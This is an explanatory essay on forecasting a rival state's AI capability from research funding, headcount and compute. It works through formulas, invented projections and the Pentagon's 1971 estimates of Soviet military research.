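# Estimating a rival state's AI capability from its research funding and number of researchers

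## What the method is and who has proposed it

Input-based estimation is a way of judging how advanced a rival state's technology is, and how soon the rival could use it, from the resources that go into the research. Analysts turn to it when they cannot test the technology. For artificial intelligence (AI), it means combining a record of what AI systems have been able to do with data on money and researchers, then projecting that record forward. The method has no agreed name, and most people who have written about it proposed only part of it. The Pentagon's charts of Soviet military research, covering 1960 to 1976, are an earlier example of a similar approach.

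A government can learn about a rival's AI from its scientific papers, budgets and job advertisements, and by trying out the systems the rival's companies release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that outsiders can get a rough idea of a deployed system's capability by interacting with it or by looking at its effects on the economy. For secret projects, the same paper turns to human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and people who leak by accident. Neither approach helps much with a system that is still two or four years from use, because there is nothing yet to try out and the people building it may not know how it will turn out. Estimating capability from research funding and the number of researchers is meant for such systems.

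### The three steps

The analyst first plots a capability trend, which is a series of measurements over time of what the technology can do. The analyst then adds the inputs, the resources a country puts into research. The two that matter most here are money and headcount, the number of scientists and engineers working on a problem, not adjusted for their skill or equipment. Finally, the analyst extends the trend, adjusts it up or down for the inputs using one of several formulas, and notes when it reaches the level that a given application stage requires. An application stage is how far a capability has moved from published research towards routine use.

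Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, count speaker recognition, which identifies a person by voice in a recording, among the security-relevant capabilities that a government could follow in open research. Suppose a rival's laboratories have halved their error rate on a standard speaker-recognition test every two years, state grants for the work have just doubled, and several institutes are hiring. An analyst might extend the trend in the error rate, assuming somewhat faster progress because of the new money, to forecast when police could rely on the system for ordinary phone calls. The analyst would have to judge how much the doubled grants will speed up the work and how low the error rate must be for police use.

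### Outputs, compute, benchmarks and the ladder to use

Outputs are what research produces, such as papers, patents, test results and working systems. They can also serve as measures of inputs. Analysts often count papers, for example, to estimate how much effort a country is putting into a field. By that measure, a country that told its researchers to stop publishing would seem to have cut its effort, even if it hadn't.

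Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, gets special attention as an input. Whittlestone and Clark write that, for language models, the compute used in development is directly related to the good or harm the model can later do. Compute also takes the form of chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide. Companies often don't disclose how much compute a particular advance took. Even so, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), outsiders can usually tell roughly which companies have a lot, and information about computing infrastructure can similarly be used to estimate states' AI capabilities, now and in the coming years.

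The first step of the method needs a capability trend, which usually comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, so it can be used to compare two systems, or this year's system with last year's. ImageNet, for example, tests whether a system can name the object in each of a large collection of photographs. Benchmarks also introduce errors into the estimate. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes the talks at an October 2019 workshop on such problems, where the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI, gathered more than 150 experts. Researchers who work on a single dataset may fit their systems to its quirks, so the scores overstate progress. Researchers also abandon a test once it becomes too easy, so a long trend has to be pieced together from tests of different difficulty. Christopher Potts of Stanford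 warned the workshop that claims of "human-level performance" on language tasks were always claims about scores on narrow benchmarks.

Progress can also slow over time. Bernard Ghanem, who had spent four years running a challenge in which systems recognise human activities in video, reported that performance was still improving each year but at a slowing rate, so a linear projection from the early results would have been too high. Amazon held a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items and stow them on shelves. Whittlestone and Clark believed the company ended it because progress had been slower than it hoped.

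Even a flawless benchmark trend gives only a level of performance, but the government wants to know when the technology will be in use. A technology goes from research paper to prototype to purchase to routine use. The usual scale for the early stages is the technology readiness level, which NASA devised for its own projects. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic surroundings, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual operation. The scale grades only the technology, so a system can be at level 9 even if an army owns just one and its soldiers never use it. To assess purchase and routine use, an analyst needs different evidence, such as purchasing records or accounts from users.

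### The proposals of 2019 to 2021

A talk by Dewey Murdick and Michael Page at the 2019 workshop came close to describing the whole method. They were at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that studies technology and national security. They explained how to answer policy questions by linking records of scholarly papers, dissertations, grants, venture capital deals, government purchases, job postings and career histories. Their example question was whether the big American technology companies would dominate the frontier of AI research in three to five years.

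They used four approaches. They compared the research output of industry and universities by their shares of the top papers. They estimated hiring rates from the number of job postings that asked for AI skills. They tracked funding through publicly visible grants, contracts and company investments. They also measured the growth of research communities and their members' affiliations to estimate when those communities would reach "a relevant level of maturity".

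The example has most of the elements of the method, including a time horizon and a threshold. But it concerns American companies, which recruit openly and whose investments leave a public trail. Murdick and Page did not try the method on a rival state, which might prefer to hide its hiring and investment. The example also considers the maturity of a research community. A large and settled community is a fair sign that a technology is coming, but it does not measure what the technology can do. Mishra and colleagues list the four lines of evidence but don't give an answer to the question, so there is no forecast to check against events. They also mention that Page had to estimate the US government's investment in AI from transactions, solicitations and budgets. Since even an American analyst has to estimate the US figure, any figure for the Chinese government will be much rougher.

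Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wanted governments to do this sort of work continuously. Earlier, as a reporter at Bloomberg, Clark had printed out old AI papers and graphed progress in computer vision and other areas, as he recalls in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, a transcript by thetranscriptdesk (2026).

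Three parts of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal are relevant to the method. Governments would monitor what share of the key inputs (talent, data, compute and the means of producing compute) each actor controls. They would assess how mature AI capabilities are in particular domains, including national security. They would also compare countries, partly through bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Whittlestone and Clark hoped this monitoring would show, among other things, which applications might become possible in two to five years. They thought this was realistic because the AI affecting society in 2021 had been openly researched and developed for well over a decade.

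They write that data on inputs may sometimes give earlier "warning signs" of important progress than test scores or monitoring deployed systems. In computer vision, for instance, companies had moved from training on millions of images to billions, and a government that noticed the change could have guessed that better systems were coming. A steep fall in the cost of useful datasets might mean that commercial products were close.

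Whittlestone and Clark do not combine the parts into the three-step method, though one can build it from their proposal. They draw no curve and do not forecast when a rival will reach any stage. They want to track inputs mostly to learn whom a government will need to regulate, and to compare countries to find a country's own strengths and weaknesses and its possible partners abroad.

### Newer models and official requests

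The newest quantitative model is *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which forecasts national power in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It multiplies a country's total compute by the fraction used to train new models, which the paper puts at nearly 70 per cent in the recent past and expects to change over the next five to ten years. Training compute and the number of highly skilled technical workers then determine how quickly new frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, can appear. Once enough of these have accumulated, the country moves up to the next generation of capability. The paper acknowledges that this threshold was chosen arbitrarily, so the model is useful for seeing how the factors might interact, but any date it produces depends on a guess.

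American lawmakers and officials have asked for both input data and forecasts. The US Congress, in its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 7511*, told working groups to assess China's investments in AI, which is a request for input data. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for regular "AI net assessments" that compare how far the security agencies of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. These would measure the application stage directly, without a projection. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the yearly defence law, comes closest to requesting a forecast. It orders a Pentagon committee to assess the possible AI "trajectories" of adversaries over various time horizons, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI),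 roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The report is due by January 31, 2027, and the law prescribes no method for it.

More requests may follow. An amendment proposed in the US House of Representatives (2026) in June would have the Pentagon start an initiative to study and prepare for AGI's possible effects on national security. Another, Guam delegate Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Commerce Department report every year on the "artificial intelligence power of China". According to Congress Docket's *Report on artificial intelligence power of china*, a summary of the bill behind that proposal, the annual report would have to cover the specifications of AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, including processing power and memory. Good indicators are scarce even for AI in general. *Artificial General Intelligence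 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasters lack real-time warning signs of rapid gains in capability, and recommended dashboards that go beyond compute and benchmark scores.

### Why inputs, and what analysts take for granted

Inputs are attractive because they are visible before results. A ministry announces a research programme and an institute advertises for staff, and the results come years later, if they come at all. During this delay, called the lag, the inputs may be all that an outsider can see.

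To make a forecast, the analyst has to assume that a given amount of money or work produces about as much progress in the rival country as it did where the analyst's figures come from, and that it will continue to do so. At the 2019 workshop, Dan Rock of MIT gave a reason to doubt this. AI is expensive to build but cheap to copy, so the amount invested may be a poor guide to the value of the result. The counts are also uncertain. The workshop's participants could not agree on who is an AI practitioner or what is an AI company, and Mishra and colleagues report that about a third of AI researchers worked for an employer outside the country where they had earned their doctorate. Counting a rival's graduates is therefore a poor substitute for counting the researchers who work there.

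The method also assumes that a rival's results come from its own inputs, although the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. And it assumes that the rival is pursuing the kind of progress the analyst measures. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. A country could make slow progress on frontier benchmarks while doing well at something its government cares about more.

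The last assumption is that use follows capability after a predictable delay. Prasanna Tambe told the workshop that there is a large gap between investment in AI and its use, and Erik Brynjolfsson stressed how long organisations take to reorganise their work around it. Both were talking about businesses. Armies and ministries may be quicker or slower, and we can't tell which from a gap measured in American firms.

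These errors may not cancel out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. It proposes collecting more and better data on inputs: the electricity that data centres draw from the grid, the number of chips that get past export controls, and lists of the most important Chinese organisations and individual researchers. These data would improve the count of the rival's resources, but analysts would still need another source for the rate at which the rival turns them into working systems.

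## How money and researchers are turned into a projected curve

Analysts usually estimate the rate at which research turns into capability using a reference country whose spending and results are both on record. To apply that rate to a rival, they need a figure for the rival's research effort, which they can't read directly from its budget.

### Adding up the effort

A rival's research budget is stated in its own currency and in the prices of its year. The analyst picks a conversion rate to express the spending in their own currency, as the Pentagon had to do for Soviet rubles, and then removes inflation with a price index called a deflator.

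Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of effective researchers, meaning headcount adjusted for expected productivity. This weights researchers by their pay, so if a country runs out of talented people and hires weaker ones at lower salaries, the weaker ones count for less.

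Wages alone make a poor deflator for AI research because much of the spending goes on compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the growth of research effort as the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices, with each price weighted by that input's share of spending. They note that no existing index fits AI research, since compute prices fall quickly and wages do not. Suppose a rival splits its spending equally between staff and compute, and its total spending rises 20 per cent in a year while wages rise 6 per cent and the price of compute falls 30 per cent. Deflating by wages alone gives a 13 per cent rise in research effort, while deflating by both prices gives 39 per cent.

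Next, the analyst adds the years together. Research done five years ago still contributes to what a laboratory can do today, so the usual input is cumulative effort, all the research built up to a given date. Economists have a standard way of adding it up, which the economist Jürgen Bitzer calls the perpetual inventory method:

E(this year) = (1 − d) × E(last year) + F(this year)

E is cumulative effort, F is the year's spending in comparable units, and d is depreciation, the share of old research that goes out of date each year. Nobody knows d very well. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, estimated it for American manufacturers between 1974 and 2003 and got a rate near zero using what the firms produced, but 20 to 40 per cent a year using their stock-market value. Hall writes that most earlier studies had used a constant rate, usually 15 per cent.

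The analyst also has to allow for the lag between effort and capability by matching this year's capability to the effort built up one, two or ten years ago. The lag varies greatly between technologies. A fighter aircraft can take well over a decade to develop, while the slow steps in AI are shorter. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put the longest training runs at three months or more.

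### Fitting the curve and reading off a date

The simplest useful link between effort and capability is a rule that the score goes up by the same number of points every time cumulative effort doubles:

S = a + b × log₂(E)

Here log₂(E) counts doublings of effort, b is the number of points gained per doubling, and a sets the starting level. If the reference country's effort doubled three times while its score rose from 20 to 44, b is 8.

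Real data are messier, and there is a well-tested way to handle them. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and technologies using the old rule that unit cost falls by a constant fraction with each doubling of cumulative production. Production is a different input from research, but the arithmetic carries over. They work with year-to-year changes. If X is the number of doublings of effort in a year and Y is that year's change in score, then

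b = sum of (X × Y) ÷ sum of (X × X)

They then check the fit by hindcasting: they estimate b from a few early years (normally five yearly changes), forecast later years whose results they already know, and record the errors. An analyst with a decade of data on the reference country can do the same before applying the method to the rival.

Researchers have made this kind of fit across countries for weapons. *The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality* (Middleton, Bowns and colleagues, 2006) scored the equipment of ten nations from 1971 to 2005 and compared it with defence research spending back to 1951. It concluded that the quality of a nation's equipment broadly matched its research spending. This gives the method some support, though weapons programmes change much more slowly than AI.

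In an invented example, a rival's score rises 8 points each time its cumulative effort doubles. At the end of 2024, its score is 40, its cumulative effort is 10 and its yearly spending is 5, growing 20 per cent a year. Field use requires a score of 60. For simplicity, the example has no lag or depreciation.

| End of | Spending in the year | Cumulative effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
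| 2025 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 45.4 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 23.2 | 49.7 |
| 2027 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| 2028 | 10.4 | 42.2 | 56.6 |
| 2029 | 12.4 | 54.6 | 59.6 |
| 2030 | 14.9 | 69.6 | 62.4 |

The rival needs 20 more points, which is two and a half doublings, so effort has to reach about 57. That happens early in 2030. Changing one assumption at a time gives these dates:

| Change to the example | Score reaches 60 in |
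|---|---|
| None | 2030 |
| Spending stays flat at 5 | 2034 |
| Spending grows 10% a year | 2031 |
| Spending grows 30% a year | 2029 |
| Yearly spending is really twice the estimate, past effort is right | 2028 |
| Past effort and yearly spending are both twice the estimate | 2030 |
| Old research depreciates 15% a year | 2031 |
| Results follow spending by one year | 2028 |
| 6 points per doubling | 2032 |
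| 10 points per doubling | 2028 |

It may look odd that doubling every spending figure leaves the date where it was. The score depends on how many times effort doubles from here, and if the true figures are 20 and 10 instead of 10 and 5, the number of doublings in each future year is the same. The algebra makes this plain. Without lag or depreciation, the number of years to the threshold is

T = log(1 + g × (M − 1) ÷ ((1 + g) × f)) ÷ log(1 + g)

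where g is the growth of spending (0.2), f is yearly spending divided by cumulative effort (0.5), and M is the multiple by which effort has to grow (5.66, or 2 to the power of 2.5). The absolute size of the budget appears nowhere. A conversion rate that is wrong by the same factor in every year therefore does no harm to the date. The damage comes from errors in growth, and from errors in the yearly flow relative to the accumulated stock. An analyst makes the second kind of error by missing a large programme that began last year, or by counting an announced budget that the ministry never spent. The two deflators above produce errors in growth. Put 13 and 39 per cent into the example and the dates are late 2030 and late 2028.

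The scale error cancels only because the analyst already has the rival's current score, 40, from another source. If the rival's system is secret, the analyst has to read the current score off the reference country's curve too, and the size of the budget then matters a great deal. Twice the effort gives a score of 48 today, and the rival reaches 60 in 2027. A bad conversion rate is therefore much more harmful when estimating the current level of a secret system than when projecting from a measured score.

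The projected date is earlier with a one-year lag than without one, because the rival earned its score of 40 with only the 5 units it had spent by the end of 2023. The 5 units it spent in 2024 have yet to affect the score.

Depreciation affects the projection most when spending stops growing. With depreciation of 15 per cent a year and flat annual spending of 5, cumulative effort levels off at about 33, because each year's new research only replaces what goes out of date. The score then stalls near 54 and never reaches 60.

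### The shape of the curve

Many forecasters ignore the inputs and extend past scores in a straight line. In the example, the rival's effort doubled from 5 to 10 during 2024, so its score rose 8 points. A straight line at 8 points a year reaches 60 in the middle of 2027, which is more than two years too early if the points-per-doubling rule is right. The line is too steep because each doubling of effort takes much more money than the last.

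But the two approaches often agree. Lafond and colleagues show that when effort grows at a constant percentage rate, a curve based on effort and a plain time trend give identical forecasts, and past data can't be used to choose between them. If a rival's spending has grown steadily and will continue to, the input data add almost nothing to a forecast that extends the trend in past scores. The input data are useful when spending growth speeds up or slows down.

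Neither kind of forecast works when a new technique appears. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, imagine an analyst forecasting protein-structure prediction from the progress made by 2016. Accuracy on the hardest proteins had risen from about 14 to 32 per cent in 22 years. At that pace, the field would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI system AlphaFold then achieved within a few years. They make a similar calculation for an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a speed-up that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. I doubt any budget figure would have corrected these forecasts, because the gains came from new methods.

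A straight line also fails near the top of a scale. A test scored out of 100 can't go past 100, and Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, point out that AI models already get perfect scores on MNIST, a well-known test of reading handwritten digits. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. An S-curve allows for the ceiling. Its usual form is

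S = C ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (x − m)))

where C is the ceiling, x is the number of doublings of effort, m is the point at which the score is half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Suppose the invented test has a ceiling of 100 and the rival is currently gaining 8 points per doubling. The S-curve reaches 60 at the very end of 2029, practically the same date as before. For a threshold of 90 the two forms come apart: the rule of points per doubling gives 2042 and the S-curve gives 2048. The ceiling is easy to find when it is the maximum mark on a test. When it is a physical or practical limit, early data hardly constrain it, and an analyst who picks C is more or less picking the answer.

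Growth economics offers a third form, with an explanation behind it. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a research production function, an equation for how much new technology a given amount of research produces. In the version that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI, it reads

yearly gain in A = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of the technology, R is the year's research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the gain, but when it is lower, the gain is smaller because some researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. When β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more research than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns in this context.

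The points-per-doubling rule also follows from this equation. If there is no duplication, adding up the yearly gains makes A^β proportional to cumulative effort, so each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies A by the same factor. A score that rises by a fixed amount whenever A doubles therefore also rises by a fixed amount whenever cumulative effort doubles.

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from computer chips. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years (Moore's Law). Bloom and colleagues found that keeping that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. Someone in 1971 who knew how many researchers there would be in 2014, but assumed each would contribute as much growth as before, would have predicted a growth rate 18 times too high.

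The factor of 18 depends heavily on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the part of each firm's research that they judged from its patents to be about semiconductors, the factor fell to 8. When they counted only Intel and AMD, it was 352, mostly because Intel accounted for just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. An analyst who follows only a rival's two most famous laboratories will misjudge growth in the same way, and errors in growth change the projected date.

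For AI, the number to look for is λ ÷ β, the returns to research, which is how many times the technology doubles when research effort doubles. Most estimates come from a debate about whether AI that does AI research could set off runaway progress, but they can be used here too. The estimates Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and his own is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

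Much of the spread comes from how people count the input. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimated research on language models from the number of published papers and got the 1.89. They also tried measuring input by OpenAI's staff and compute after late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training about threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, those figures give returns of about 0.96. In the invented example, raising the gain per doubling from 8 points to 16 would bring the date forward from 2030 to 2027.

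Ho and Whitfill acknowledge gaps in both counts. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from computer vision, and counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose work OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress might be due to better data, which neither headcount nor compute measures. Borrowing is a bigger problem when estimating a rival state's capability, because the state can read the whole world's published research while an analyst counts only the state's own.

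### Can researchers stand in for compute?

So far "effort" has been a single number. A rival may have plenty of researchers and few chips, or the reverse, and then the forecast depends on how well one makes up for the other. Economists usually write this as

R = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute for research, L is researchers' labour and w is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can replace the other. When it is below 1 they are complements, and the scarce one holds everything back. At zero, extra researchers with no extra compute achieve nothing at all.

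Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how far the firms shifted towards compute as its relative price fell. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. But AI models also grew, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the biggest current model. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

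So the same data support opposite conclusions. If compute and labour have equal weight and a rival hires ten times as many researchers without buying any more chips, its research effort rises 4.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all when it is zero.

I wouldn't put much weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute that year went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced compute, the 2.58 also dropped to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.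 Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Later work hasn't settled whether compute and research labour are complements or substitutes. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test, which suggests that the two are complements. But *TasteVal* (2026) found that an AI system doing research got better results the more it reasoned, so thinking can apparently replace some experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

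Several modellers assume that researchers and compute are mild complements. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at 0.83, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At the same value, a rival with ten times the researchers and the same compute would get 2.8 times the research.

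Even people who agree on σ can disagree about the weights. Douglas and Verstyuk set σ at 1 and give compute a weight of 0.20 and labour 0.80, based on how much American research organisations spend on pay. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about 0.67, based on AI companies' spending. If a rival had ten times the compute and the same staff, its research effort would rise 1.6-fold under the first weighting and 4.7-fold under the second. Ho and Whitfill's figure seems better for a frontier laboratory today. Douglas and Verstyuk's may suit older or more academic research, and their model fits the number of AI papers and patents over several decades fairly well.

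### Giving a range of dates

With this much uncertainty, giving a single year is misleading. The quickest way to show a range is to rerun the projection with low, middle and high values for the inputs that matter most. In the invented example, these could be spending growth of 10, 20 or 30 per cent a year, and current yearly spending of half, equal to or double the estimate. The nine combinations give dates from 2027 to 2035, with 2030 in the middle.

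That covers errors in the inputs. The score will also stray from the curve, and Lafond and colleagues have a formula for how far:

variance of the forecast error = s² × (τ + D² ÷ Q)

Here s is the typical yearly deviation from the curve, τ is the number of years ahead, D is the number of doublings of effort expected in that time, and Q is the sum of the squared yearly doublings in the data used for the fit. The τ term accounts for random shocks, which accumulate each year. The other term accounts for error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with the distance projected. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) divides the error of a simple time trend into the same two parts.

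Suppose the invented score typically strays 2 points a year, and the analyst fitted the slope to eight years in which the reference country's effort rose by half a doubling a year. If the errors are normally distributed, the rival's chance of scoring 60 or above is about 25 per cent at the end of 2028, 47 per cent at the end of 2029, 65 per cent at the end of 2030 and 85 per cent at the end of 2032. These figures take the spending path as given, so the full range of uncertainty is wider.

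A Monte Carlo simulation combines both kinds of error. The analyst gives each uncertain quantity a range, then has a computer draw a random value from each range and calculate the date, thousands of times. Tadepalli's model of AI research, with six uncertain inputs and 200,000 draws, is a good template. He also calculates how much of the uncertainty would go away if each input were known exactly. Knowing just the rate at which AI becomes more efficient would remove 45 per cent of it. An intelligence agency could use the same calculation to decide what to collect next.

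Errors that share a cause should be drawn together. If the conversion rate is uncertain, the analyst should draw one factor and apply it to both past and yearly spending. Drawing separate factors would vary the ratio of yearly to past spending, which an error in the conversion rate can't change, and make the range too wide.

Tadepalli warns against reading the share of draws with a given outcome as the probability of that outcome, since the share depends on the ranges he chose. The rival's future budget is especially ill-suited to random draws because its government hasn't decided on it yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional forecasts, which suit this case well. The forecast could be around 2030 if spending keeps growing by 20 per cent a year and around 2034 if the government freezes it, each with its own range.

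## The Pentagon's chart of Soviet military research, 1960 to 1976

In March 1971, John S. Foster Jr., the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Soviet Union would put 40 to 50 per cent more effort into military research that year than the United States, a difference of about $3 billion. His office judged that the United States was two to three years ahead in weapons technology, but that if current trends continued, the lead could be gone by 1976 or have turned into a Soviet lead of several years.

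Foster's office had carried out every step of an input-based estimate, from measuring a capability trend to projecting it forward. The details are on record because Senator Thomas McIntyre, who chaired the committee's research subcommittee, asked Congress's auditors how the office had reached its figures and how reliable they were. The auditors replied in July with a letter, the General Accounting Office's *Comparison of Military Research and Development Expenditures* (1971), and with a secret staff study that has since been declassified, the General Accounting Office's *Department of Defense Methodology*.

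The auditors lacked most of the underlying intelligence and were not allowed to see the supporting papers, so they could check the arithmetic and the reasoning but not the raw evidence. The CIA did all the costing of Soviet military research for the Pentagon, as CIA director Richard Helms told the White House in *Senator McIntyre's Request to the General Accounting Office* (1971).

### The secret part of the science budget

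The Soviet government published one figure a year for defence. Almost nobody in the West accepted it as the true total, according to *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker, 1980), a RAND Corporation analyst's statement to a House intelligence subcommittee. American analysts instead looked for military research spending in the Soviet science budget. Most of that budget was "all-union" funding, which paid for science of national importance. Moscow itemised some of this funding and kept the rest secret.

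Foster's office argued that the secret part paid for military research. It estimated that this part had grown from about $5 billion in 1960 to about $13 billion in 1968. It reasoned that so much money should have produced impressive results somewhere, and that the only spectacular Soviet results were in weapons, space and atomic energy. Helms had assumed much the same in 1967, when he wrote in *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* that the science budget "probably covers the bulk" of research for space and defence.

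Soviet data had not shown the size of the secret part of the science budget since 1958. The analysts took the trend in its share of the budget between 1950 and 1957 and extended it through the 1960s. The General Accounting Office reconstructed this trend and got a share of 70 per cent for 1960 and 76 per cent for 1965, neither of which anyone had observed.

The auditors then tried to reproduce the intelligence estimates from public sources. They took total Soviet science spending, including buildings and equipment, from a 1969 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and multiplied it by the extended share. For 1960, 70 per cent of $7.6 billion is $5.3 billion, the same as the intelligence figure. For 1965, 76 per cent of $14.0 billion is $10.6 billion, and the intelligence figure was $10.5 billion. In the years between, the two series never differed by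 more than $0.2 billion. A reader could therefore have calculated almost exactly the CIA's totals from the OECD report and a share from the 1950s.

An article in the 1969–70 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had already guessed that Foster used the Soviet science figures, because his published estimates followed them so closely. It concluded that nobody could reliably infer military research spending from such data. Most specialists hadn't tried, and the rough estimates that others had made differed by 50 to 100 per cent or more.

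Foster's office conceded that SIPRI was "probably correct" about what one could learn from the published budget alone, but replied that SIPRI lacked other evidence, including the dollar cost of the Soviet space programme, assessments of each side's technological position, and checks on manpower and facilities. This reply is reasonable if the other evidence could have shown that the total was wrong. However, the total itself still came from the science budget.

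The science budget also covered only 70 to 80 per cent of Soviet spending on science. Economic organisations and other parts of the state budget, perhaps including the Ministry of Defence, paid for the rest. Foster's office assumed that any military research outside the science budget grew at the same rate as the research inside it. If projects had moved between the science budget and the Ministry of Defence, the estimate would have shown a change in military research even if the total had stayed the same.

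SIPRI and the American agencies still disagreed a few years later. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that SIPRI estimated Soviet spending on military research at up to $10 billion a year, while US intelligence estimated $16 billion to $20 billion. The United States was spending about $8 billion.

### Two dollars to the ruble

The official exchange rate was about $1.11 to the ruble. Authorities generally agreed that using it would make the Soviet research effort look much too small, because it did not reflect what the same research would have cost in the United States. Experts used rates from $1.30 to $3.50, and the CIA used $2. Many specialists thought $2 to $3 was reasonable for military research, so the General Accounting Office noted that the chosen rate might even understate the Soviet effort.

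Foster's officials defended their rate by pointing to the Soviet civil space programme, which was fairly open, so American analysts could estimate what the same work would cost in the United States. Comparing that cost with Soviet spending would give a rate for aerospace work. The auditors didn't see how this was possible, because the number of rubles spent on civil space was hidden in the secret Soviet budget. They also questioned whether a rate for aerospace would apply to the rest of military research.

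The officials also told the auditors that they would adjust the exchange rate until the rubles they had identified matched the dollar cost of the results they had observed. Because the results were fixed, they said, the exchange rate and the military share of the budget were "coupled", and anyone who knew one could work out the other. This makes the method partly circular, since a good fit between spending and results is no evidence for a rate that was chosen to produce that fit.

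Even a correct dollar rate tends to make a rival's effort look larger. Each country uses more of whatever is cheap at home, so its effort looks larger when valued at the other country's prices. Economists call this the index number problem. Becker notes that the CIA's rough ruble comparisons of total military spending showed a smaller Soviet advantage than the dollar comparisons did.

### Subtracting the space programme

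The secret budget paid for civil space flights as well as weapons. The analysts used a NASA formula to estimate what the Soviet civil space programme would have cost the United States, then subtracted this estimate from the total and counted the rest as military research. For 1968, they subtracted about $5 billion from $13 billion, leaving $8 billion, and for 1972, $4 billion from $17 billion, leaving $13 billion.

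The result is a residual estimate, obtained by subtracting known items from a total, so errors in the items or the total also affect it. It can also change much faster than the total. Between 1968 and 1972, the total rose by about 30 per cent and the military residual by about 60 per cent, partly because the analysts thought that spending on civil space had fallen.

George Low, NASA's acting head, wrote that trying to separate Soviet civil and military activities in space would be "speculative at best". He wrote this for the record of a Senate hearing held the day before Foster's statement.

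The subtraction also makes the conversion rate more important than in a simple projection, where a constant error in it cancels out. Here the space programme is already in dollars, so changing the rate changes the total but not the amount subtracted from it. With the rounded figures in the General Accounting Office study, the range of expert rates gives these results for Soviet military research:

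| Dollars per ruble | 1968, $ billion | 1972, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 104% |
| 2.00 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 63% |
| 3.50 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 45% |

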